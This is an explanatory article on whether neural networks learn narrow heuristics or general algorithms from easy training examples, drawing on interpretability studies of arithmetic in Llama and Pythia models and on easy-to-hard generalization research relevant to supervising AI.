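# Heuristics or general algorithms: what neural networks learn from easy examples

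## Why perfect answers on easy problems do not show what was learned

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers supply examples with known answers rather than writing the procedure the network follows, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers. Many procedures can give the right answers on any finite set of examples, and training only has to find one of them, so matching the answers doesn't show which procedure the network learned.

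The examples are often easy. "Easy" and "hard" here describe problems of the same task that differ in size or in the number of steps that depend on each other. For example, adding two 3-digit numbers is easy and adding two 30-digit numbers is hard. A network that adds 3-digit numbers perfectly may have learned a method that works at any length, one that works only on 3-digit numbers, or one that works only on the particular 3-digit numbers chosen as examples. Addition is a common test case because everyone agrees on the right procedure and a computer can check any answer, but the same question comes up for board games, street maps, graphs and sorting.

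### Four ways to fit the same examples

At least four kinds of solution can correctly answer every problem in a training set of three-digit sums, such as 231 + 346 = 577.

A network that memorizes sums stores each one with its answer, as a lookup table does, so it cannot work out a sum it has not stored.

A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and is right or helpful only where that pattern is informative. An example for addition problems is "If the last digits are 1 and 6, the answer ends in 7." This rule is always correct, but it gives only the last digit of the answer. If the training set is skewed enough, a single heuristic can give the right answer to every example in it.

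A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose separate effects add up to an answer, with no overall procedure putting them in order. For 231 + 346, one rule might respond to numbers near 230 and 350 by raising the score of every answer from 570 to 585. Another might raise the score of every answer that ends in 7. Only 577 gets a higher score from both rules, so it becomes the answer.

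A general algorithm gives the right answer on every instance of a task, whatever its size, given enough steps and memory. Schoolbook addition is an example. Starting from the right, it adds the two digits in each column plus any 1 carried from the previous column, writes the last digit of the sum, and carries a 1 to the next column if the sum is 10 or more.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes what several language models use to do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorization and a robust algorithm. Belinkov, who co-wrote the paper, wondered in a 2025 conference talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, whether the description might fit language models well beyond arithmetic.

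The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Schoolbook addition includes a memorized table of the 100 sums of two single digits. It differs from a pure lookup table in how much must be stored as problems grow. There are 100 pairs of one-digit numbers, a million pairs of three-digit numbers (counting leading zeros) and 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. A lookup table needs an entry for every pair, while the algorithm needs only the same 100 entries and the carry rule.

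### A pupil who never saw a carry

Suppose a teacher sets only three-digit sums in which no column reaches ten. A pupil who practises on these learns to add the two digits in each column and write one digit. This rule gets all of the teacher's sums right, but it fails when a column reaches ten. For 7 + 5, the pupil writes the 2 and leaves out the ten.

If the digits are chosen at random instead of by the teacher, each column has 100 equally likely pairs. When the upper digit is 0, all ten lower digits keep the total below ten; when it is 1, nine do; and so on, down to one when it is 9. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 pairs, so a column produces no carry with probability 0.55. A single carry makes the answer wrong, because the rule drops the carried ten. Since the columns are independent, the rule is right on a random *n*-digit sum with probability 0.55<sup>*n*</sup>.

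| Test | Answers the pupil gets right |
|---|---|
| New three-digit sums, again without carries | 100% |
| Random one-digit sums | 55% |
| Random two-digit sums | 30% |
| Random three-digit sums | 17% |
| Random ten-digit sums | 0.25% |
| Ten-digit sums without carries | 100% |

The top row is the standard test in machine learning, which checks the network on examples held back from the same source as its training data. It is a good test for memorization, because a lookup table would fail it, but it cannot distinguish the pupil's rule from real addition. That requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Random three-digit sums qualify, even though they are no longer than the training examples. Random ten-digit sums also test length generalization, the ability to give right answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.

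The bottom row shows that length alone doesn't cause the pupil's errors. Long random sums are hard for this rule only because they are more likely to contain the one case it is missing. Other solutions can fail on long inputs for a different reason. A lookup table of three-digit sums, for example, has no entries for ten-digit sums, with or without carries. You can't tell from a low score on larger problems which of these failures occurred.

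A high score on problems of the training size is also weak evidence that a network learned the general algorithm, even when the test includes every kind of column. Suppose a subtler flaw makes the network get one column in a hundred wrong. It would still get 97% of three-digit sums right, and many people would attribute the errors to noise, but it would get only 37% of hundred-digit sums right.

The pupil's rule is a shortcut, a solution that fits the training data through a regularity that does not hold in general. A gap in the examples does not always produce a shortcut. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on sums of 3 to 7 digits, then had it make its own training answers for longer sums by solving short blocks and joining the results. This method fails when a carry crosses the join. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45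 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the right answer is 3405. The researchers removed every such case from the training data, yet the network still solved test sums with a carry at the join, at lengths up to 23 digits. The data still included carries inside the blocks, and the researchers suggest that the network had learned carrying as an operation it could apply at other positions.

On another task in the same study, the gap remained. The network had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string, and the glued answers never contained a run longer than those in the two halves. Overall accuracy was high, but it was close to zero on strings where a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

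### Why this matters for supervising AI

People can label easy cases reliably, but they also want AI systems to be right on hard ones, including some that no person can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists two ways to train a system for work that is hard to supervise. One is to break the work into pieces that people can judge. The other is to train on easier tasks and trust that what the system learns will carry over to harder ones. This second approach depends on the network having learned something closer to addition than to the pupil's rule. If it hasn't, its answers on the easy cases won't reveal the problem, and there are no labels for the hard cases that would.

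Two studies from 2024 gave the bet some support. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, fitted language models to easy questions and tested them on hard ones, such as college science after high-school science. They asked how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy labels recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

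Each term is the accuracy on the hard test after fitting to easy data, hard data or no data. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, but in one comparison it fell from 74% to 57% when the training questions dropped from 8th-grade to 3rd-grade level. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used human supervision only on the three easiest levels of a set of competition problems. They trained a model to score solutions at those levels, then used its scores to help choose better solutions at the two hardest levels and train a model to produce them.

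Neither result is quite about learning a procedure from easy examples. Hase and colleagues think the easy questions drew out knowledge the models already had from pretraining, and do not conclude that the models learned new skills.

Later work has been less encouraging on the whole. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of models instead of human opinion, and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved mostly at levels near the one they were trained on. They improved less as the gap widened, and sometimes did worse than before training. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues suspect that the 2024 studies overestimated the effect, partly because the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. In *Three Concrete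 Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with difficulties that real ones tend to have, such as a political slant more conspicuous than the truth of a statement, and found no technique that worked reliably. In *POPE* (2026), mixing easy problems into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did not help a model solve hard ones. But in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances improved results on harder ones under every method except plain fine-tuning on example answers. So the method and the task both matter, but we can't tell why from accuracy figures alone.

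### The parts of a transformer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one computes robustly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts, and that behavioural tests cannot tell them apart until some input makes them disagree. One response is to examine the computation inside the network. Most of the networks researchers have examined this way are transformers, the design behind today's language models.

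A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens. In Llama3-8B, an open language model, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. At each token's position, the model keeps a running state, a long list of numbers that initially describes the token. Each layer then adds to these numbers.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions; one head might copy what the model holds about 226 to the position of the equals sign. MLP neurons, which make up the feed-forward part of a layer, work within a single position. Each neuron computes one number from the running state, its activation $a_n$, and adds a fixed vector $v_n$ in proportion:

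$$\text{output of the layer's neurons} = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_N v_N$$

After the last layer, the model turns the running state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities, giving token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

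The network adds up its neurons' contributions, so many neurons can each slightly raise the score of the same answer without any of them computing it. This is how such a network can contain a bag of heuristics.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's running state. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer to an arithmetic problem at every layer and position of Llama3-8B. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from about the middle of the network onwards. Such probes are useful for finding where the answer first becomes readable.

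A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls this a main limitation, because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the fact, and the model's own task plays no part in it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task. Similarly, a network that follows the no-carry pupil's rule has both digits of a column in its running state, so a probe could well learn to report whether they add up to ten or more. An incautious researcher would then conclude that the network represents carries, even though it would still get 7 + 5 wrong.

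To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they set a part's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure what gets worse. This tests cause and effect, but imprecisely, because it removes everything the part does at once. If performance drops, the part may have mattered because it handles numbers or because it detects that the text is a sum. Setting outputs to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the damage.

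Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the one from another input. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its internal values, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's output swapped for the saved one. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, the component carries something that distinguishes the two problems. For the pupil's rule one would swap in a units column that overflows and watch the tens digit of the answer. If it never moves, no carry is getting through. (For addition, admittedly, asking the network 17 + 15 is quicker. Patching earns its keep where nobody knows which case is missing.)

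*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap determines what is tested. Putting a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a value from a broken run into a working one tests whether the part is necessary. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, so a researcher might wrongly dismiss A, but breaking A reveals its role. If either A or B is enough, breaking A changes nothing because B still produces the output. Real models contain such backups, so a part can look less important than it is. A patching result is also evidence only about the kind of prompt the researcher used, such as three-digit sums.

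Faithfulness measures how much of a model's behaviour a chosen set of parts reproduces alone. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the chosen set *c* with its average and recorded NL, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Then they computed

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ means that every part has been averaged away. With made-up numbers: if the whole model scores 1, the fully averaged one 0.5 and the chosen parts 0.98, faithfulness is 0.48/0.5, or 0.96. The real figure for their arithmetic circuit was also 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations.

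That score is high, but it measures the logit of the right answer as a stand-in for accuracy, and it covers only problems the model already solved, with numbers no larger than 1,000. It also shows which parts of the model produce the answers, but not how. A set of neurons that carries out schoolbook addition and a set that holds a thousand narrow rules could both score 0.96. Telling them apart requires checking what each neuron responds to.

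## How separate heuristic neurons add up to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues checked this for Llama3-8B. For each neuron that mattered to the model's arithmetic, they recorded which problems made it fire and which numbers it promoted. They gave the model no extra training on arithmetic and no worked examples in the prompt, so whatever they found came from ordinary language training. As their running example, they used the problem from the patching test, 226 − 68 = 158.

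### Bringing the two numbers together

The model first processes each number separately. In the first layer, one neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. The layer adds the features its neurons detect to the running state at that number's position.

Attention heads then copy the results to the position of the equals sign. Three of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads do this for every operation. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, including these three, while multiplication needs 20. Even with 20 heads, the multiplication circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well, with a faithfulness of 0.90 compared with at least 0.96 for the others.

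The researchers also blocked any information that had reached a number's position from earlier in the prompt, and the circuit worked as well as before. So the three heads carry information about 226 and 68 only separately. The subtraction must happen at the last position, in the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, where probes can also first read the answer.

### What one neuron contributes

To understand a neuron, a researcher needs to know what makes its activation $a_n$ large and what adding its vector $v_n$ does. In the simpler models, the activation is

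$$a_n = \sigma(x \cdot k_n)$$

where $x$ is the running state entering the layer, $k_n$ is a list of learned input weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that lets large positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. Llama models multiply this by a second weighted sum of $x$, but the idea is the same: the neuron fires when the running state matches a learned pattern.

To get the logit of a token $t$, the model multiplies the running state by a list of output weights $u_t$, so one firing neuron changes that logit by roughly

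$$\Delta z_t \approx a_n \, (v_n \cdot u_t)$$

This estimate, called the logit lens, leaves out a rescaling step and anything later layers do in response. It lets a researcher list the numbers a neuron promotes without running the model on any problems.

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with the logits of other numbers in the range, such as 157 and 163. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic because the neuron responds to the two numbers in the problem jointly and promotes plausible answers.

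An indirect heuristic responds to one operand at a time, and the numbers it promotes often make no sense as answers. One neuron in layer 16 fires in additions with small operands, yet the numbers it promotes most include 922 and 873. The researchers suggest that such neurons often supply features for later layers. If so, some heuristics in the bag have to run before others.

### The types of rule

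The researchers identified five types of heuristic from the firing patterns. The range, remainder and digit types can apply to either operand or to the result.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example with 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The number lies in an interval | "Result from 150 to 180" fires |
| Remainder | The number leaves a given remainder when divided by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15 | "First operand even" fires; "result divisible by 8" does not |
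| Digit pattern | The number has given digits in given places | "Result has a 5 in the tens place" fires |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Does not fire |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Does not apply |

Schools don't teach some of these rules. For example, one neuron in layer 30 fires in multiplications that involve multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, which range from 364 to 975, are all multiples of 13.

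The researchers then had a program sort the neurons. For each operation, they took the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total. These were about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, and they were enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high. The sets for any two operations overlapped by 54% on average.

Most experiments used operands from 0 to 300, which allow 301 × 301 = 90,601 additions. The model gets 97% of these right, so it can't be using one neuron per addition.

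For each neuron and each rule, the program counted the problems that fit the rule, took the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. For rules about the result, it also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the right answer. The program gave a neuron the rule's label if the overlap was at least 60%, and one neuron could have several labels. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

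That figure depends on which rules people thought to include and how strict the threshold is. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%, and 60% is a low threshold for such broad rules. For a narrow rule, such as a result that ends in 64, chance overlap is around 1%, so a score of 60% is strong evidence of a match. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand, and they list the human choice of rule types as a limitation.

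Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same matching method on Llama3-8B with a shorter list of rules, one for each possible digit in each place of the result. Only 66 of their 320 most important addition neurons matched any rule, though a shorter list will naturally match fewer neurons. A simple classifier trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together predicted each digit of the result correctly more than 90% of the time. So the neurons carry more information about the digits than their strongest responses show, and a one-line label probably leaves out part of what each neuron does.

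### How small increases single out one number

A made-up example shows how such broad rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three groups of neurons fire on "226 − 68 =". The first raises the logit of every number from 150 to 180, the second raises the logit of every number with a 5 in the tens place, and the third raises the logit of every number that ends in 8. Each group adds $w$ to each logit it raises.

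Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 gets all three increases. Twenty numbers get two, 188 get one and the other 791 get none. The probability of 158 is therefore

$$P(158) = \frac{e^{3w}}{e^{3w} + 20e^{2w} + 188e^{w} + 791}$$

The probability of the correct answer is 11% when $w$ is 2, 70% when $w$ is 4 and 95% when $w$ is 6. Even at 11%, the model would answer correctly if it always chose the most likely token, because each of the twenty runners-up has only about a 1.5% probability. If the tens group stopped working, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. A real model has many more rules, and many of them overlap, so it may still answer correctly after losing one group.

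The example assumes that some neurons already detect that the result will lie between 150 and 180. Detecting this from 226 and 68 is itself a rough subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues show when each neuron fires, but they explain in less detail how its inputs make it fire only on those problems. So there is still room for a rival account, in which the same models add by rotating numbers around circles.

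### Removing neurons

If the answer comes from adding up many rules, disabling one rule should lower accuracy mainly on the problems it covers, and the model should still solve some of those using the other rules. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons that matched one rule to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fit the rule, and by less on the others.

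The researchers give two reasons why the damage was not greater. Some neurons fail to fire on many of the problems their rule covers, so they were already contributing little to those answers. Each problem also fits several rules, so other neurons still promote the right answer.

In another test, the researchers removed neurons whose rules fit each problem. For "226 − 68 =", these included neurons for an even first operand and for a result between 150 and 180. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers chose the neurons using only their labels and the problem, so this is good evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do.

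Du and colleagues got a similar result with fewer neurons. Setting their 320 addition neurons to zero cut Llama3-8B's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while doing the same to 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. They could also steer the model toward a chosen wrong answer. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the 50 neurons most important for 6 to zero and moved the 50 most important for 7 to their usual values on sums ending in 7. Such edits produced the intended last digit 81% of the time and the intended tens digit 68% of the time. For the hundreds digit, the success rate was only 39%, even with 100 neurons. On the last digit, the method worked only 49% of the time in a smaller Llama model and 42% in a larger one.

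All this shows that different neurons matter for different problems, but a procedure could still connect them. If you removed the parts of a mechanical adding machine that handle the digit 8, it too would fail mainly on sums containing an 8.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suspect that many heuristic neurons are parts of mechanisms that each handle one digit of the result. A number's remainder when divided by 5 depends only on its last digit, so a neuron that detects results with remainder 4 could be part of the mechanism for the units digit. A neuron that detects results from 200 to 290 could be part of the mechanism for the hundreds digit.

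They looked for groups of neurons in Llama3-8B that are sensitive to a single digit column, then swapped one group's activations between sums. In their example, the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578, and the units group receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. The output becomes 573. Swapping a group changed only its own digit, to the value from the other sum, in 51% of trials for the units group, 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group.

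They also ran the test suggested earlier for the pupil who never saw a carry. When they swapped in a units column that adds up to 10 or more, the units digit of the answer usually changed, but the tens digit did not go up by 1. Since Llama3-8B gets most sums right, including those with carries, some other part of the model must handle carrying.

Baeumel and colleagues examined individual neurons only in a small follow-up, whose results they call preliminary. Their column groups were also large, containing about 60% of the neurons in each layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which treats neurons of this kind as a shared module for addition, points to an even smaller core. It reports that switching off all but 28 of the neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, lowered accuracy on addition only from 95% to 86%. Most of the errors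 involved larger numbers. The other layers were still intact, so those 28 neurons were not doing the addition alone.

### Why some answers are wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few rules cover it, or because those that do are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors.

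They then added up how much all the matching neurons raised the logit of the right answer, counting both how strongly each neuron fired and how much it promoted that number. This total was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong. In the made-up example above, this would be like one group adding less than its share to 158, so that a neighbouring number ended up with a higher logit. The comparison covers only 100 problems. The difference suggests where the model falls short, but we can't use it to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

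Du and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. Llama3-8B gave 388 wrong answers in their test of the last digit, and strengthening the neurons for a chosen digit corrected 213 of them. (To use this as a repair, you would have to know the right digit already.)

The circuit search used only problems the model had solved. This matters little for Llama3-8B, which answers between 84% and 97% of problems correctly, depending on the operation. It matters much more for the older models. Pythia-6.9B answers only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, so its subtraction circuit describes what happens on only that 4%. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division problems have the answer 0 once the fraction is dropped.

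The four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) are old, and none is close to the strongest current systems. Within this group, the more accurate models showed no sign of using a different method. Llama3-70B gets 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for Llama3-8B, and removing the neurons whose heuristics fit the problem hurt it at least as clearly as it hurt the weaker models.

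### The same problem in symbols, code and words

A model can solve a problem in one form and fail the same problem in another. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of a set of 2,520 multiplications when they were written in symbols, 97% when they were written as Python code and 65% when they were written as word problems. It might have separate rules for each form, or one set of rules that some forms activate less reliably.

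Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models. They ranked the neurons separately for each form and kept those near the top of all three lists. The models kept most of their performance when all the other neurons in the middle and late layers were replaced with their average activations, provided the lists were long enough. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each list were enough. Removing only the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

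They then looked for problems that a model solved in one form but not in another. They ran both versions, copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one at the last position, and left everything else unchanged. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, copying from code or word problems into symbols corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

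Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the state of shared neurons, not from separate circuits. The result is strong evidence that all three forms use the same neurons to write the answer, but weaker evidence about how the model computes it. The successful run contained the same two operands, and by the last position its neurons were already promoting the right number, so copying their state carries over most of the answer. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for instance if the model misread which operation a word problem called for, and the transplant would hide it.

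The labels were also less stable than the neurons. When the researchers labeled neurons by heuristic type separately for each form, only 31% of the shared neurons got exactly the same set of labels in all three. This is far above chance, and partial agreement was much higher. Still, a neuron that looks like a range detector in a symbolic sum may get an extra or different label when the same sum appears in a story.

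### How the rules build up during training

A network could start with one method and later replace it with another. To see whether this happens with arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues looked at copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 steps during training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually during training. At each stage, some of the neurons that would serve as heuristics at the end already had the same role, and their share grew over time. Other neurons served as heuristics for a while and then lost importance. The ones that lasted accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero in every copy of the model, so it is unlikely that a separate method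 was working alongside them. What happened before step 23,000 is unknown.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a similarly gradual change in how language models represent numbers. Signs that a model encodes a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 grew smoothly from the start of training. The paper's explanation is that language models are continually trained on new text, so they never spend a long period memorizing one fixed set of examples.

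### Which digits a model learns first

Everything so far in this section concerns numbers below 1,000 that the model reads and writes as single tokens. Schoolbook methods are harder to use on such numbers, because the model doesn't receive the digits separately and has to produce the whole answer at once. By contrast, when a model that uses one token per digit answers 347 + 231, its first step only has to produce the 5 of 578. In Gemma 2 9B, which works this way, Baeumel and colleagues found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds column at that step and none sensitive to the units column.

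Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, studied learning in this digit-by-digit setting. They put spaces between the digits so that each was its own token, and trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. They measured accuracy for each digit of the answer. The first and last digits were right more than 95% of the time, even with the smallest training set, which had 6,480 examples. The middle digits of the longer products were right only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

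Their explanation is that models begin with shortcuts that use very few input digits. A shortcut $s$ predicts one digit of the answer from some of the input digits by replacing all the others with zeros and multiplying what remains. Its quality is the share of problems on which this gives the right digit:

$$Q(s) = \Pr\big[\text{digit } j \text{ of } (a_{\text{masked}} \times b_{\text{masked}}) = \text{digit } j \text{ of } (a \times b)\big]$$

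In 48 × 39 = 1872, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, so a shortcut that uses two input digits gives the 2. The same shortcut works for every product, so its quality is 1. For the first digit, rounding both numbers down to a multiple of ten gives 40 × 30 = 1200, which correctly starts with 1. This shortcut is useful, but it fails for 93 × 47 = 4371, where 90 × 40 = 3600 starts with 3 instead of 4. The 7 in 1872 is harder to get because it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 8 × 9, so no pair of input digits is enough.

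Deng and colleagues computed how well each digit of the answer could be predicted, at best, from only a few input digits. These predictions were good at both ends of the answer and poor in the middle, matching the pattern in the models' accuracy. They conclude that models learn simple shortcuts first and use more input digits only when errors remain, without ever learning the multiplication algorithm.

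The match supports Deng and colleagues' claim about the order of learning, but their evidence against an algorithm is weaker. A network slowly learning schoolbook multiplication would probably also master the last digit first, because it takes one product and no carry, and the middle digits late, because they take the most products and carries. The researchers compared the models' answers with the shortcuts available in the data and did not examine the neurons. The low accuracy on the middle digits does show that these models had not learned a working algorithm from their examples. More training might have given them one, or only a longer list of shortcuts.

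## Evidence that the same models use one general addition procedure

Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the problems that made them fire. Other researchers have studied how the same models, or closely related ones, represent numbers. Several conclude that the models use one procedure for every sum, adding the numbers by adding angles.

### Adding on a clock face

Adding hours on a clock face is addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after division by 12. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees, and adding three hours moves the hand another 90. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is 1 o'clock. This method works for any pair of hours, but the answer doesn't show how many full turns the hand made.

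A network can do the same for any modulus $p$ by storing each number $t$ as a point on a circle:

$$(\cos wt,\ \sin wt), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the number of times you go around the circle while counting from 0 to $p$. This representation is called a Fourier feature. It encodes a number's remainder modulo the circle's period, which is how far you count before returning to the same point.

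The network holds coordinates, not angles, so it can't simply add the angles. It can get the coordinates of the sum from two identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

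Neel Nanda and others had found this procedure in small networks trained on modular addition, which often learn it only long after they have memorized their examples. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Every term in the two identities multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and attention can do this kind of multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned attention with constant weights, the network still learned to add modulo 59, but by another method.

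They call the other method the Pizza. It starts by averaging the two points:

$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos wa, \sin wa) + (\cos wb, \sin wb)\big] = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. That takes absolute values instead of products, and ordinary neurons can compute those easily. The logit is

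$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the method fails when that distance is zero. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but the numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the clock, so all three midpoints fall on the centre and the network can't use them to distinguish the sums.

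No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles it got 91.4% right. Each circle has its own value of $k$, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on the others.

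### One template for both methods

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91, every number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders when divided by 7 and 13; only 10, for example, leaves remainders 3 and 10. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number from 0 to 90 that matches both results.

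A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use, but a network can get something similar. Take $k = 17$, one of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network. Adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 steps of 1/59 of a turn, which is two full turns and one step. The nearest neighbours of 10 on this circle are therefore 3 and 17, followed by 24 and 55. A neuron that fires most strongly for 10 will fire almost as strongly for these. Like 10, the numbers 3, 17 and 24 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but 55 doesn't, because counting down from 3 by 7 passes zero and wraps round to 55.

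Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset (an exact coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder). The sets from several circles overlap at the right answer. The researchers call the whole scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

It needs surprisingly few circles. Suppose a network uses $m$ randomly chosen circles for addition modulo $n$ and adds up their cosines. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

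$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For even odds ($\rho = 0.5$) and a modest margin ($\delta = 0.1$), four circles are enough for $n = 59$, and nine are enough for $n = 59{,}000$. The number of circles in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Tests of the account covered networks of one to four layers. Replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings. Deeper layers of transformers needed some extra terms. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that gave exact remainders.

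The case for one template is good, but it holds only at a fairly abstract level of description. To predict which sums a network will get wrong, you still need to know whether it has Pizza or Clock circles, because only Pizza circles fail on nearly opposite pairs.

### Which numbers the circles confuse

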